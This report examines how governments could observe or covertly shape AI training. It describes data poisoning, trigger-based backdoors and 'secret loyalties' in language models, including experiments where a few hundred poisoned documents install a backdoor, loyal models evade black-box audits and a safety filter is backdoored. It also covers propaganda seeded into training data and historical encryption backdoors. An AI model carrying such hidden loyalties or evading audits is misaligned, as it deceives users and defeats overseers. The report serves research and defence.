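# Government access to AI training: legal limits, oversight and disclosure of covert influence over models

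## What does it mean for a government to observe or influence AI training?

Government access to AI training is the contact state agencies have with the making of an AI model, as distinct from their use of the finished product. Agencies test models before release, buy them, press developers to change them, and could try to alter them in secret. Few rules deal with this directly, so lawyers mostly have to rely on laws written for surveillance, covert action, government purchasing and software flaws.

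Training matters because a model's behaviour comes from it. Programmers write ordinary software as instructions that other programmers can read, but a modern AI model learns from examples. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network act on one another, and training adjusts those numbers to reduce the model's mistakes. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that a scanning tool can flag a changed line of code, but tampered training data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

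### The training pipeline

The training pipeline is everything that turns data into a released model, including the code, machines and people. Its stages overlap in practice. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by many governments.

Developers first collect text, images and code from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a standard form. Outsiders can see the public web pages but usually not which ones the developers kept. They can still influence the data a good deal, because anything published online may be used to train a future model. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content, according to NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute.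 Miyazono writes in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* that there is already evidence that Russian-run websites produce propaganda to influence training data.

In the best-documented case, a state influenced models this way, though it may not have meant to. For their 2026 Nature paper, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of an open training dataset for text that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained Llama-2-13b, an openly available model, further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

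The evidence for commercial models is less direct, because outsiders cannot inspect their training data. Human raters judged commercial models' answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable in Chinese than in English in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. That finding is only a correlation, but together with the Llama experiment it is good evidence that a government can influence training without access to any developer.

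Next, in pretraining, the developer runs the model through billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Outsiders can see almost none of this process. Someone inside the company could read the code, the logs and the saved copies of the weights, and perhaps so could someone at a firm that rents out the chips. The same person might also be able to alter them. Crude damage to the weights usually shows up as a sudden jump in the model's error, which developers record at each saved copy. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which an attacker trains a tampered model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. A developer can catch a swap by comparing the weights' digital fingerprint with the one on file, but this is much harder during training because the weights keep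 changing.

Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to make it good at reading X-rays. Developers also do much of the work of shaping a model's conduct after the base model is trained, and some publish their aims. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants in its Claude models, and says that it "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training. The fine-tuning examples mostly come from private sources, so tampering with them generally takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne think it likely that companies vet this data less strictly than data from the web.

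In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so whoever sets the scores influences the model. The grader may be a person stating a preference or a program that checks whether code runs. If a developer trains on its users' reactions, outsiders also have a small opportunity to influence the model, because a coordinated group could draw out slanted answers and then give them "thumbs up" ratings.

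Developers alternate between this later training and tests until the model meets their specification. Outside testers, including the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), may get to question a model before its release. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren 2026) reported that in May 2026 the Trump administration was considering giving intelligence agencies a bigger role in such assessments. Questioning a model does not change its weights, but the findings can lead the developer to retrain it, which does. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* calls evaluation "dual-use" because the access that lets a government check a model also gives it a way to shape one.

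When releasing a model, the developer either publishes the weights, so that anyone can inspect and modify a copy, or keeps them private and lets customers query the model over the internet. The developer also adds filters and standing instructions, and continues to update them and the model. A new filter can change what users see without any training. Even after release, outsiders know little about how the most advanced models were developed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds this especially true of models that companies use only internally.

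### Observation, influence and mere use

A government observes AI training when it sees data, code, logs, weights or unreleased models without changing them. It influences training when it does anything that changes what a model learns or how it behaves. Influence is defined by its effect, so the Chinese press counts even if its editors never considered language models. In information security terms, observation threatens a system's confidentiality (the secrecy of what is in it), while influence threatens its integrity (the assurance that nobody has tampered with it).

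A government that only uses a finished model neither observes nor influences its training. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the US Department of Defense signed agreements with seven companies on 1 May 2026 to run their AI on its classified networks. Running a model on secret documents does not change its weights. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that the department also wanted companies to train models on classified data. Each company would put a copy of its model in an accredited data centre, where only staff with a security clearance could access it. This would influence training with the developer's full knowledge. The model that the public uses would not change unless something from the classified copy entered the developer's main pipeline.

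Observing training can also make it easier to influence later. An agency that copies a company's data filters has not changed anything, but it now knows what kind of poisoned document would pass through them.

### Who knows

The same change to a model can raise different legal problems depending on who knows about it. The cases in this table are hypothetical.

| Who knows | Example | Main legal questions |
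|---|---|---|
| The public | A testing agency announces that it will examine a company's next model, and later publishes its findings. | Does the agency have the power to ask, and may the company refuse? |
| The developer's leadership only | An official asks the chief executive to make a model evasive about a weapons programme. Engineers carry out the change without learning where it came from. | Can the government compel the change or the silence? What does the company owe its users? |
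| A few employees | An intelligence service persuades two engineers to add examples to the fine-tuning data and to keep this from their managers. | Can employees consent for the company? Do they break the law, and does a government request protect them? |
| Nobody at the developer | An agency breaks into a data supplier and plants documents that teach the next model to write faulty code for one foreign ministry. | What authority does the agency have? Who reviews the operation, and must anyone ever tell the developer? |

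If a company's leadership knows that a government is observing or influencing training, the company can take legal advice, bargain, refuse, or go to court. Its users and most of its staff have none of these options. A nondisclosure order, which forbids the recipient to reveal a government demand, may also prevent the company from warning the people who rely on the model.

The two engineers know what is happening, but they have no obvious authority to agree to it on their employer's behalf, and the company cannot contest something its managers have never heard of. The engineers also did not break in, since they had every right to be in the system. Banerjee and Aarne, writing about hostile insiders, note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. They say other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against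 hacking, but they know of no court that has tested that law on authorised employees who subvert a model through their normal access. If an engineer acts at the request of the home government, there is the further question of whether that request is a defence.

If nobody at the developer knows that the government is observing or influencing training, the developer can't consent to it or, in practice, challenge it in court. Any check has to come from inside the government or from a duty to tell the developer afterwards. If the operation aims to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role, US law may treat it as covert action, which has its own rules.

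Government influence over a model's training is covert if it is hidden from the developer, or if some people at the developer know about it but the model's users don't. Secret observation is different because it doesn't change the model people use, though an agency that secretly copies the weights may still wrong the developer.

### Three kinds of hidden change

Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. NIST distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model or the training process directly. Banerjee and Aarne sort the results of these methods into three kinds, any of which a government could in principle aim for.

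Systematic bias is a consistent slant, for example in favour of a ruling party. It is the easiest form of influence to find, because an evaluator can ask the model many politically sensitive questions and look at the pattern of answers. It is harder to agree on what a neutral answer would be. Removing a slant is also harder, because nobody can easily trace it to particular documents among the trillions of words in the training data.

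A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a specific trigger is present. The trigger might be a phrase, or a sign that the model is working on a particular government's software. An attacker can also require two triggers at once, including one that would never appear in the developer's own tests. Researchers have built working backdoors in experiments.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for models that scheme on the actor's behalf in a wide range of situations, without a trigger. When they wrote, they thought models were not yet capable of this but might soon be. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the term more widely, for any model that someone has intentionally caused to serve a specific actor without disclosing this to users, operators or auditors. Such a loyalty may be active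 all the time or only after a password is given, and it may lead to one fixed action or let the model choose how to act. The wider meaning is more useful in law, where it matters whose interests the model serves and who hid the fact. But it makes the categories overlap, because a backdoor that an intelligence agency plants to get into a rival's computers is also a secret loyalty.

It is hard to infer intent from a model's behaviour. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended, but users would have received the same answers if it had been intended. If xAI's account is right, the case falls outside the agenda's definition, which requires intent. It is not clearly outside the definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*,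 a 2026 conference paper whose abstract does not mention intent.

### What is at stake

Governments have good reasons to want access. Their own staff depend on these models, increasingly in military work, and a model with a backdoor could fail them when someone else chooses. Suspicion can fall on domestic companies as well as foreign actors. In a lawsuit with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that the company's control over its weights would let it insert a backdoor or a "kill switch", according to *AISN 71 Cyberattacks and Datacenter Moratorium Bill*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety. The judge doubted that the case was really about sabotage. The worry is still coherent, and a buyer who can only question a model can do little to settle it.

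Safety testing is another reason for government access, since officials cannot judge the dangers of a model they have never examined. Protection from foreign powers is a further reason. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the US government has its own security interest in stopping Chinese laboratories from copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Such campaigns came to light in February 2026. Protecting models can itself require deep access. Banerjee and Aarne want teams from the US intelligence agencies to test developers' security by attacking it, and they want private firms to try to poison frontier models, the most capable ones of their time.

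Developers and users have competing interests. Weights and training methods are valuable property, and giving a government a copy creates another opportunity for theft. Decisions about what a model will and will not say resemble editorial decisions, so government pressure on them raises free-speech problems. Users rely on a model's output but cannot see what shaped it. NIST describes attackers who exploit that trust, and a lawful agency could exploit it through the same mechanism.

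Democratic control is the easiest interest to overlook. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that every US body now in a position to evaluate frontier models sits in the executive branch, which also awards contracts, grants chip export licences and enforces competition law. That branch has much more reason to check models for loyalty to China or to a developer than for loyalty to itself. The foundation's argument is about incentives, and it gives no example of an administration planting such a loyalty. A company might also slant its model towards an administration's preferences without being asked. Congressional offices largely use the same commercial models as the public, so such a slant would also reach the staff who oversee the executive.

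## Can a government change a model without being noticed?

Experiments show that a model can be changed without being noticed, at least if the model is small and the change is narrow. Researchers have planted backdoors with a few hundred documents, and have trained models to favour one politician in a way that auditors mostly missed. No publicly documented case appears to show an intelligence agency secretly altering a leading developer's model. That is only mildly reassuring, because the experiments suggest such a change would be hard to find.

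### How little poisoned data is enough

Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models would then be fairly safe, because even a small share of their data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

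The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Larger models got more data, as they normally do. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each dataset, meant to teach the model a simple backdoor that made it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text, and almost anyone can publish a few hundred web pages.

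The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor. The model still did about as well on standard tests of ability, so a developer who looked only at those tests would not have noticed anything wrong.

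These results have limits. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives a developer's later training. When they trained another model to switch from English to German on a trigger, further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. Souly and colleagues consider earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive to be inconclusive.

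### A secret loyalty and its auditors

A government would probably want a model to do something more useful than produce gibberish. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models that favour a particular politician. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model, on about 60,000 invented conversations. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

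The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, at all three model sizes. When the researchers substituted a different politician, it appeared in at most 1% of conversations. On ordinary requests, the models' output was almost the same as before.

The researchers then tried to find the loyalty as an outside auditor would. All their audits were "black-box", meaning that the auditor could give the model text and read its output, but could not examine its weights. The audits differed in how much the auditor knew beforehand. Some used scripted probes, such as asking the model about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer. Others used Petri, an automated tool that holds whole conversations with a model.

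| What the auditor knew | Scripted probes that exposed the loyalty | Automated audits |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% | No clear difference from untouched models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
| What sets this loyalty off, but not whom it serves | 0% | No clear difference |
| Whom it serves, but not what sets it off | 0–17%, depending on the probe and model | Little difference |
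| Both | 18% for the middle-sized model | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations, but in 70% for one untouched model |

Even a fully informed auditor had trouble detecting the tampering, because extreme prompts can also draw bad answers from an unaltered model. Comparing the results with those for other politicians did work. On the middle-sized model, scripted probes found loyal behaviour 18% of the time for the politician it was loyal to and 4–8% for four others. An auditor with no suspect would have to repeat this for every plausible beneficiary and set of circumstances, which Lamerton and Roger think would take too many resources to do exhaustively.

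Each zero in the table is based on 30 answers per probe and model, so a true rate of several per cent could easily have produced it. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in the automated conversations than in the researchers' own tests, which made it harder to detect but would also make it less useful to an attacker.

Auditors who can examine the weights may do better. In earlier experiments that Lamerton and Roger cite, methods that examine the weights recovered some hidden objectives and detected simple backdoors, while direct questioning recovered nothing under realistic conditions. But Lamerton and Roger did not try these methods on their own models, and it remains unclear whether the methods would work on a model trained to defeat them.

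Checking the training data looked more promising. The researchers asked another AI model to rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven that received the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. Those results would be enough to start an investigation. However, if the poison were as rare as in the 250-document experiment, a random sample of 100 would almost never contain any, and the developer itself would have to screen all the data.

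The two experiments together do not show that 250 web pages can make a model loyal to a government. In the same Qwen model, a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger took fewer than 900 examples to install, while the loyalty took the whole set of about 60,000 conversations. For now, installing a loyalty of this kind seems to require a recruited insider.

### What has turned up in released models

One person has apparently poisoned a major released model. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get round the model's safeguards. No state was involved, but a state could use the same method.

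State influence is easier to see in the slant of models' answers. Waight and colleagues, who found Chinese state media throughout an open training dataset, also tested commercial models for it by giving them the first half of phrases typical of that media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed ordinary Chinese web text, so they had probably seen the material in training. When the team trained Llama further, articles scripted by the state shifted its answers more than other state-controlled news about the same events did, so the effect isn't only due to Chinese news being more favorable to China.

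A developer could not remove this material just by blocking state outlets, because only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread elsewhere. The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

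Newer models have the same problem. Messing, who co-wrote the state media study, reran its main tests on current models. Every one still showed the gap between Chinese and English answers, and they reproduced state media phrases considerably more often than the older models had. Even so, the original team thinks the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional".

In a comparison of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Some of its English answers used official slogans such as "whole-process people's democracy". The cause could be its training data, its developer's choices or Chinese rules on what models may say, but it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

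### The Pravda network

The evidence of intent is better in Russia's case. In February 2024 VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed a network of more than 190 websites, now called the Pravda network, that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a new language model, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data more than to reach human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

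Leaked plans from another Russian operation are more explicit. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the Social Design Agency, which the United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned. The agency planned to create fake think tanks and imitations of Wikipedia for AI companies to scrape into their datasets, and one operation aimed at Germany had monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. The plans and quotas are good evidence of what the agency wanted, but they don't show that it succeeded.

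Estimates of the effect differ widely. In March 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* reported an audit of ten chatbots by Sadeghi and Blachez for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda articles* reports that they identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in the rest.

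Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They repeatedly put 13 questions to four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually without endorsing the claim. They also criticised the NewsGuard audit for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated false claims with answers that flagged them. A German broadcaster's test found the network cited in just two of 30 queries, according to the Czech news report *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* (Centrum.cz).

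Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, citations of Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. They attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately tested such subjects in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers.

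So the high and low estimates can both be roughly right. Most users will seldom see this material, but someone who asks about an obscure or invented event may well get the Russian version. A propagandist can also create a data void by making up a story that nobody else covers, so attributing these answers to data voids doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation.

Few of these results show that anyone has changed a model's weights. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so they can repeat a page that was never in their training data. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examines 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the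 assistants retrieve web pages.

A developer can stop its chatbot from retrieving a site as soon as someone identifies it, but removing what a model has already learned is much harder. *TildeOpen LLM* describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the data before training, but developers can do this only for campaigns they know about.

### Do attackers or defenders have the advantage?

So far, no released model has been proven to have a deliberate secret loyalty to a state. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that researchers should nevertheless prioritise the problem now. Customers and the press can object when a developer openly biases its model, but a secret bias must first be detected, which is a technical problem. The stakes also grow as models write more code and help to build their successors.

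*A research agenda for secret loyalties* finds weaknesses in each of the main defences. Harmless-looking data can pass a trait from one model to another, so filters that check the content may miss the trait. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Researchers who examine a model's internal workings may struggle to distinguish loyalty to a person from ordinary knowledge about that person. The software that monitors a model may also be compromised. In one experiment, 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter.

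The case is strongest as a warning about where the technology is heading. Researchers have demonstrated many of the separate components, but it is still unclear whether anyone can yet build a broad loyalty, in which the model itself decides when and how to help whoever it is loyal to.

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, published in May 2026, Banerjee expects secret loyalties in AI models to become a serious risk within a few years. But he argues that they are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model develops harmful aims that nobody intended. An attacker has to make the loyalty survive later training, and leaves clues that an accident would not.

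Several of the advantages he describes depend on who the attacker is:

- **Few suspects.** Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority people whom a loyalty might serve, or 500 to 2,000 if one includes all the insiders with access to training. Auditors can test for each by name. But in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, knowing the right name raised detection to 17% at best.
- **Cross-checking.** One attacker is unlikely to get inside every company, so models from different developers can check one another's work. This helps less against poisoned web pages, which every developer may collect, or against a home government with influence over all of them. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, leaving no equal to check it.
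- **Human instructions.** He expects attackers to use a company's own AI research agents to install a loyalty, so the company could look for suspicious requests in its employees' chats with them. An agency that plants documents on the web would leave no such request.
- **Catching the culprit.** A company that traces a loyalty to an employee can dismiss that person, and prosecutors can bring charges. Banerjee accepts that this works less well against foreign states. It would work worse still if the culprit were acting for the government that decides whether to prosecute.

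He also argues that defenders could copy an attacker's method and learn what traces it leaves, though he calls this a weak claim. He makes a good case that defence is possible against a rogue employee or a foreign spy. His case is weaker when the attacker is the developer's own government, which may have lawful access, influence over several companies and control of the investigation.

### Why the law needs records as well as tests

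A law that forbids covert changes to models, or requires developers to report any tampering they discover, would do little if nobody could detect the tampering. Passing a black-box test is weak evidence that a model has not been tampered with, so a regulator that relied on such tests would miss some of the most serious cases.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. If an agency persuaded two engineers to add examples to the fine-tuning data, a log could show who added them and when, even if the finished model passed every test. The log would not identify an agency that poisoned web pages, but once somebody exposed the pages, as VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network, the developer could check which of its models had been trained on them.

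Records can reveal tampering only if the people who can alter a model cannot also alter the records. Banerjee is not confident that leading companies have the necessary logging and monitoring. A duty to keep records would have to apply from the start of training, before anyone suspects tampering, because a developer cannot later log what it failed to record.

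## What happened when agencies secretly shaped security products?

No agency is known to have altered a leading AI model, so the best evidence of how such an operation might go comes from encryption products. The US National Security Agency (NSA) very probably arranged to hold a hidden key to a US government standard. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned a maker of cipher machines, and the FBI secretly ran an encrypted phone service. In the first two cases, people gave warnings years before the truth came out, but officials either trusted the agency or couldn't prove anything.

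### Dual_EC: a standard with a hidden key

Encryption needs random numbers to make secret keys. Computers usually produce these numbers with an algorithm that expands a short random seed into a long series of bits. Anyone who can predict the series can work out the keys and read the messages.

The NSA designed an algorithm of this kind called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual_EC. It keeps a secret internal number and uses two published values, P and Q, to update that number and produce output. If P and Q are unrelated, nobody should be able to work back from the output to the internal number. But someone who chooses P and Q together can keep a third number that links them. Anyone with this hidden key can recover the internal number from a short stretch of output and calculate everything the generator will produce next. Other people can't tell from P and Q whether anyone has such a key.

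Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, notes that the standard also included a way to choose P and Q that proves nobody has a key, but that apparently nobody ever used it. Kelsey is a cryptographer at NIST, which published the standard.

The NSA first proposed Dual_EC to a private-sector standards committee, and NIST based its own standard on the committee's draft. Researchers pointed out the possible hidden key in 2005, and in 2006 others showed that the output was slightly biased. NIST published the standard that year anyway, with the NSA's P and Q as the recommended values. Suppliers who wanted NIST to certify their version had to include those values.

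*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that includes individual reports by outside experts, explains this decision most fully. NIST staff told the experts that the Defense Department was already using the algorithm, and that they had thought a hidden key unlikely. NIST had no specialist in the relevant mathematics, while the NSA had a great deal of expertise, and the staff accepted the NSA's statement that the bias did not need fixing. Discarding more of each output would have fixed the bias, but it would also have made a hidden key impractical to use. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, suggested that this might be why the NSA had objected.

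NIST had some reason to trust the NSA. In the 1970s the NSA had influenced an earlier standard, DES, and outsiders suspected sabotage because some of the changes were unexplained. Cryptographers later discovered a new method of attack and realised that these changes protected DES against it. But the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which weakened DES, and Felten knew of no technical reason for that.

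The security writer Bruce Schneier warned publicly about Dual_EC in 2007. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. Threatpost, a security news site, reported that RSA Security made Dual_EC the default random number generator in BSAFE, a set of encryption tools that other companies build into their products. More than 50 certified encryption modules included Dual_EC, although many may never have used it.

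In September 2013 the press reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to put weaknesses into commercial encryption systems and influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, and it later removed the algorithm from the standard. RSA also told its customers to switch. Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a hidden key, though nobody has published the key.

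The expert panel had open access to NIST's staff, but the NSA sent nobody to its main meeting, and the panel could see the NSA's correspondence with NIST only after the NSA had cleared it. So the review explains how NIST came to accept the algorithm, but not who at the NSA approved it. The committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more openly and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. NIST promised to name NSA co-authors and answer every public comment. It also planned to keep better records, because its staff had struggled to find the drafts, minutes and analyses that would show what had happened.

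Kelsey thought these procedural changes were mostly not enough to prevent another Dual_EC, and put more weight on independent expertise and a change of culture at NIST. The law still required NIST to consult the NSA about its standards. A 1989 agreement had also allowed either agency to refer a disagreement to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and NIST could not act until it was resolved. The agencies dropped that clause in 2010. Felten thought an NSA veto would have been inappropriate and possibly illegal.

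### Juniper: someone else uses the same component

In December 2015 the networking equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that unknown attackers had added code to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Companies used these devices for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016) reverse-engineered the software for *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* and found two separate vulnerabilities. One let an attacker log in remotely as an administrator. The other let anyone who recorded VPN traffic decrypt it if they had the right key. To create this second vulnerability, the attackers had changed little more than the value of Q, a constant in the Dual EC random number generator.

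Juniper's devices already used a generator based on Dual_EC, and whoever replaced the number Q presumably kept the matching key. In Cryptography Engineering's *On the Juniper backdoor*, the cryptographer Matthew Green dates the change to 2012, so it went unnoticed for about three years. According to CIO's *Juniper VPN backdoor*, someone outside the company noticed that Juniper's repair had returned one number to an older value, and the researcher Ralf-Philipp Weinmann identified that number as Q. Juniper declined to explain further.

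The attackers only needed to find a product with a component that could have a hidden key, not to steal the NSA's key. Felten had warned of something close to this in 2014, when he wrote that being free to choose new values for P and Q would let a supplier or a malicious insider create such a key. Felten also concluded that none of the suspected NSA weaknesses in NIST's standards could be used only by the NSA, although some people defend secret weaknesses on the ground that only the agency that made them can use them.

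### Crypto AG: the agencies own the company

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to dozens of governments, including those of Iran, India, Pakistan, Libya, Egypt, Chile and Argentina, according to Reuters. US agencies had an understanding with its Swedish owner from the 1950s, and in 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly took it over. The company exported some machines with strong encryption and others with encryption weak enough for the agencies to break. The BND left at the end of 1993. In February 2020 journalists reported on the CIA's internal history of the operation, and the Swiss parliament's delegation for intelligence oversight (GPDel) opened an inquiry.

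The GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) shows how close investigators came to exposing the operation. In 1977 the company's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and ordered weaknesses in the machines it sold abroad. The police asked army specialists to examine a suspect machine, but the specialists did not get one until 1982, from a neighbouring country. They found that its circuits did not match its manual, but this was not enough to prove or disprove the claim. They then concentrated on the safety of Switzerland's own machines, and the inquiry lapsed.

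The police investigated Crypto AG again in 1994. Iran had imprisoned one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying, and the company dismissed him soon after his return. Officers interviewed him and 20 other current and former staff, directors and advisers, but only two of them could describe any manipulation. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein and closed the case in 1995 without learning who the owner was.

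The Swiss foreign intelligence service had already learned of the ownership in autumn 1993 and was collecting technical details so that it could break the weak machines itself. When the police asked, it told them it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the company. Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew. The Americans later agreed to give the Swiss the information they needed, and the GPDel concluded that this made Switzerland partly responsible for what Crypto AG did.

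The defence minister did not learn of this until August 2019. Two years earlier, the director of the merged intelligence service had refused to accept a written note about it. The GPDel had questioned officials about encryption in 2007 and 2009, but none of them mentioned Crypto AG.

The GPDel found nothing illegal in a Swiss service and a foreign one jointly using a Swiss company to spy abroad. It objected that a few intelligence officers had made a decision that belonged to ministers. In its reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the Swiss cabinet (Bundesrat) agreed that the service should have told ministers. It rejected the GPDel's call for new tools of control, because a rule already required the service to report all its operations to the minister every year. It thought the problem was that staff intended to keep this operation secret. That is a fair point, but it also means that a duty to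 report does little if the only people who know about an operation are the ones who would have to report it.

Other attempts to hold someone responsible mostly failed. Swiss officials withdrew the general export licences of two successor companies and filed a criminal complaint over past exports, and police seized almost 400 devices. Prosecutors dropped the case in December 2020. They assumed the machines had been weak, but found that the Swiss service had had a sufficient legal basis for cooperating since 2002. The cabinet did agree to define which intelligence activities it must be told about and which it must approve.

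The inquiry also depended on luck in finding records. Its most useful files were in a former military bunker. The intelligence service had broken its own rules by destroying some of its correspondence with foreign partners between 2011 and 2014.

The GPDel believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, but another Swiss company did. A post on the intelligence blog Electrospaces, *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), cites the broadcaster SRF, which identified the company as Omnisec and reported that its customers included Swiss intelligence and the bank UBS.

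### ANOM: the police run the service

ANOM sold stripped-down phones that could only message one another. Its customers were criminals who believed the messages were private. Criminal Legal News' *FBI's Encrypted Phone Sting* traces the idea to the FBI and federal prosecutors in San Diego, who were investigating similar companies such as Phantom Secure. They shut down rivals while offering a replacement of their own. The FBI took control early in the company's life and worked with its owner to add a backdoor, according to Vice's *One of Anom's Top Alleged Sellers Flown to U.S. to Face Charges*. The backdoor let the FBI read every message.

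The FBI ran the operation with Dutch and Swedish police, and 16 other countries cooperated, according to Wahl's *Trojan-Encrypted Device Reveals Criminal Activities*. Lithuania, one of the 16, supplied an important part of the legal basis. The FBI asked it for legal assistance in 2019, and a judge in Vilnius signed an order on 3 October that year, according to LRT (2025), Lithuania's public broadcaster. The messages were stored on a server in the Lithuanian city of Šiauliai. The Baltic Times' *FBI stored Anom phone data on server in Lithuania* reports that the FBI received copies two or three times a week and passed them to partners elsewhere.

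Lithuania had asked the FBI to keep its role confidential. The FBI wrote in a document that it could name the country "neither now nor in the future". Lithuania's role became public only when someone leaked it to 404 Media, which reported it in *Revealed*.

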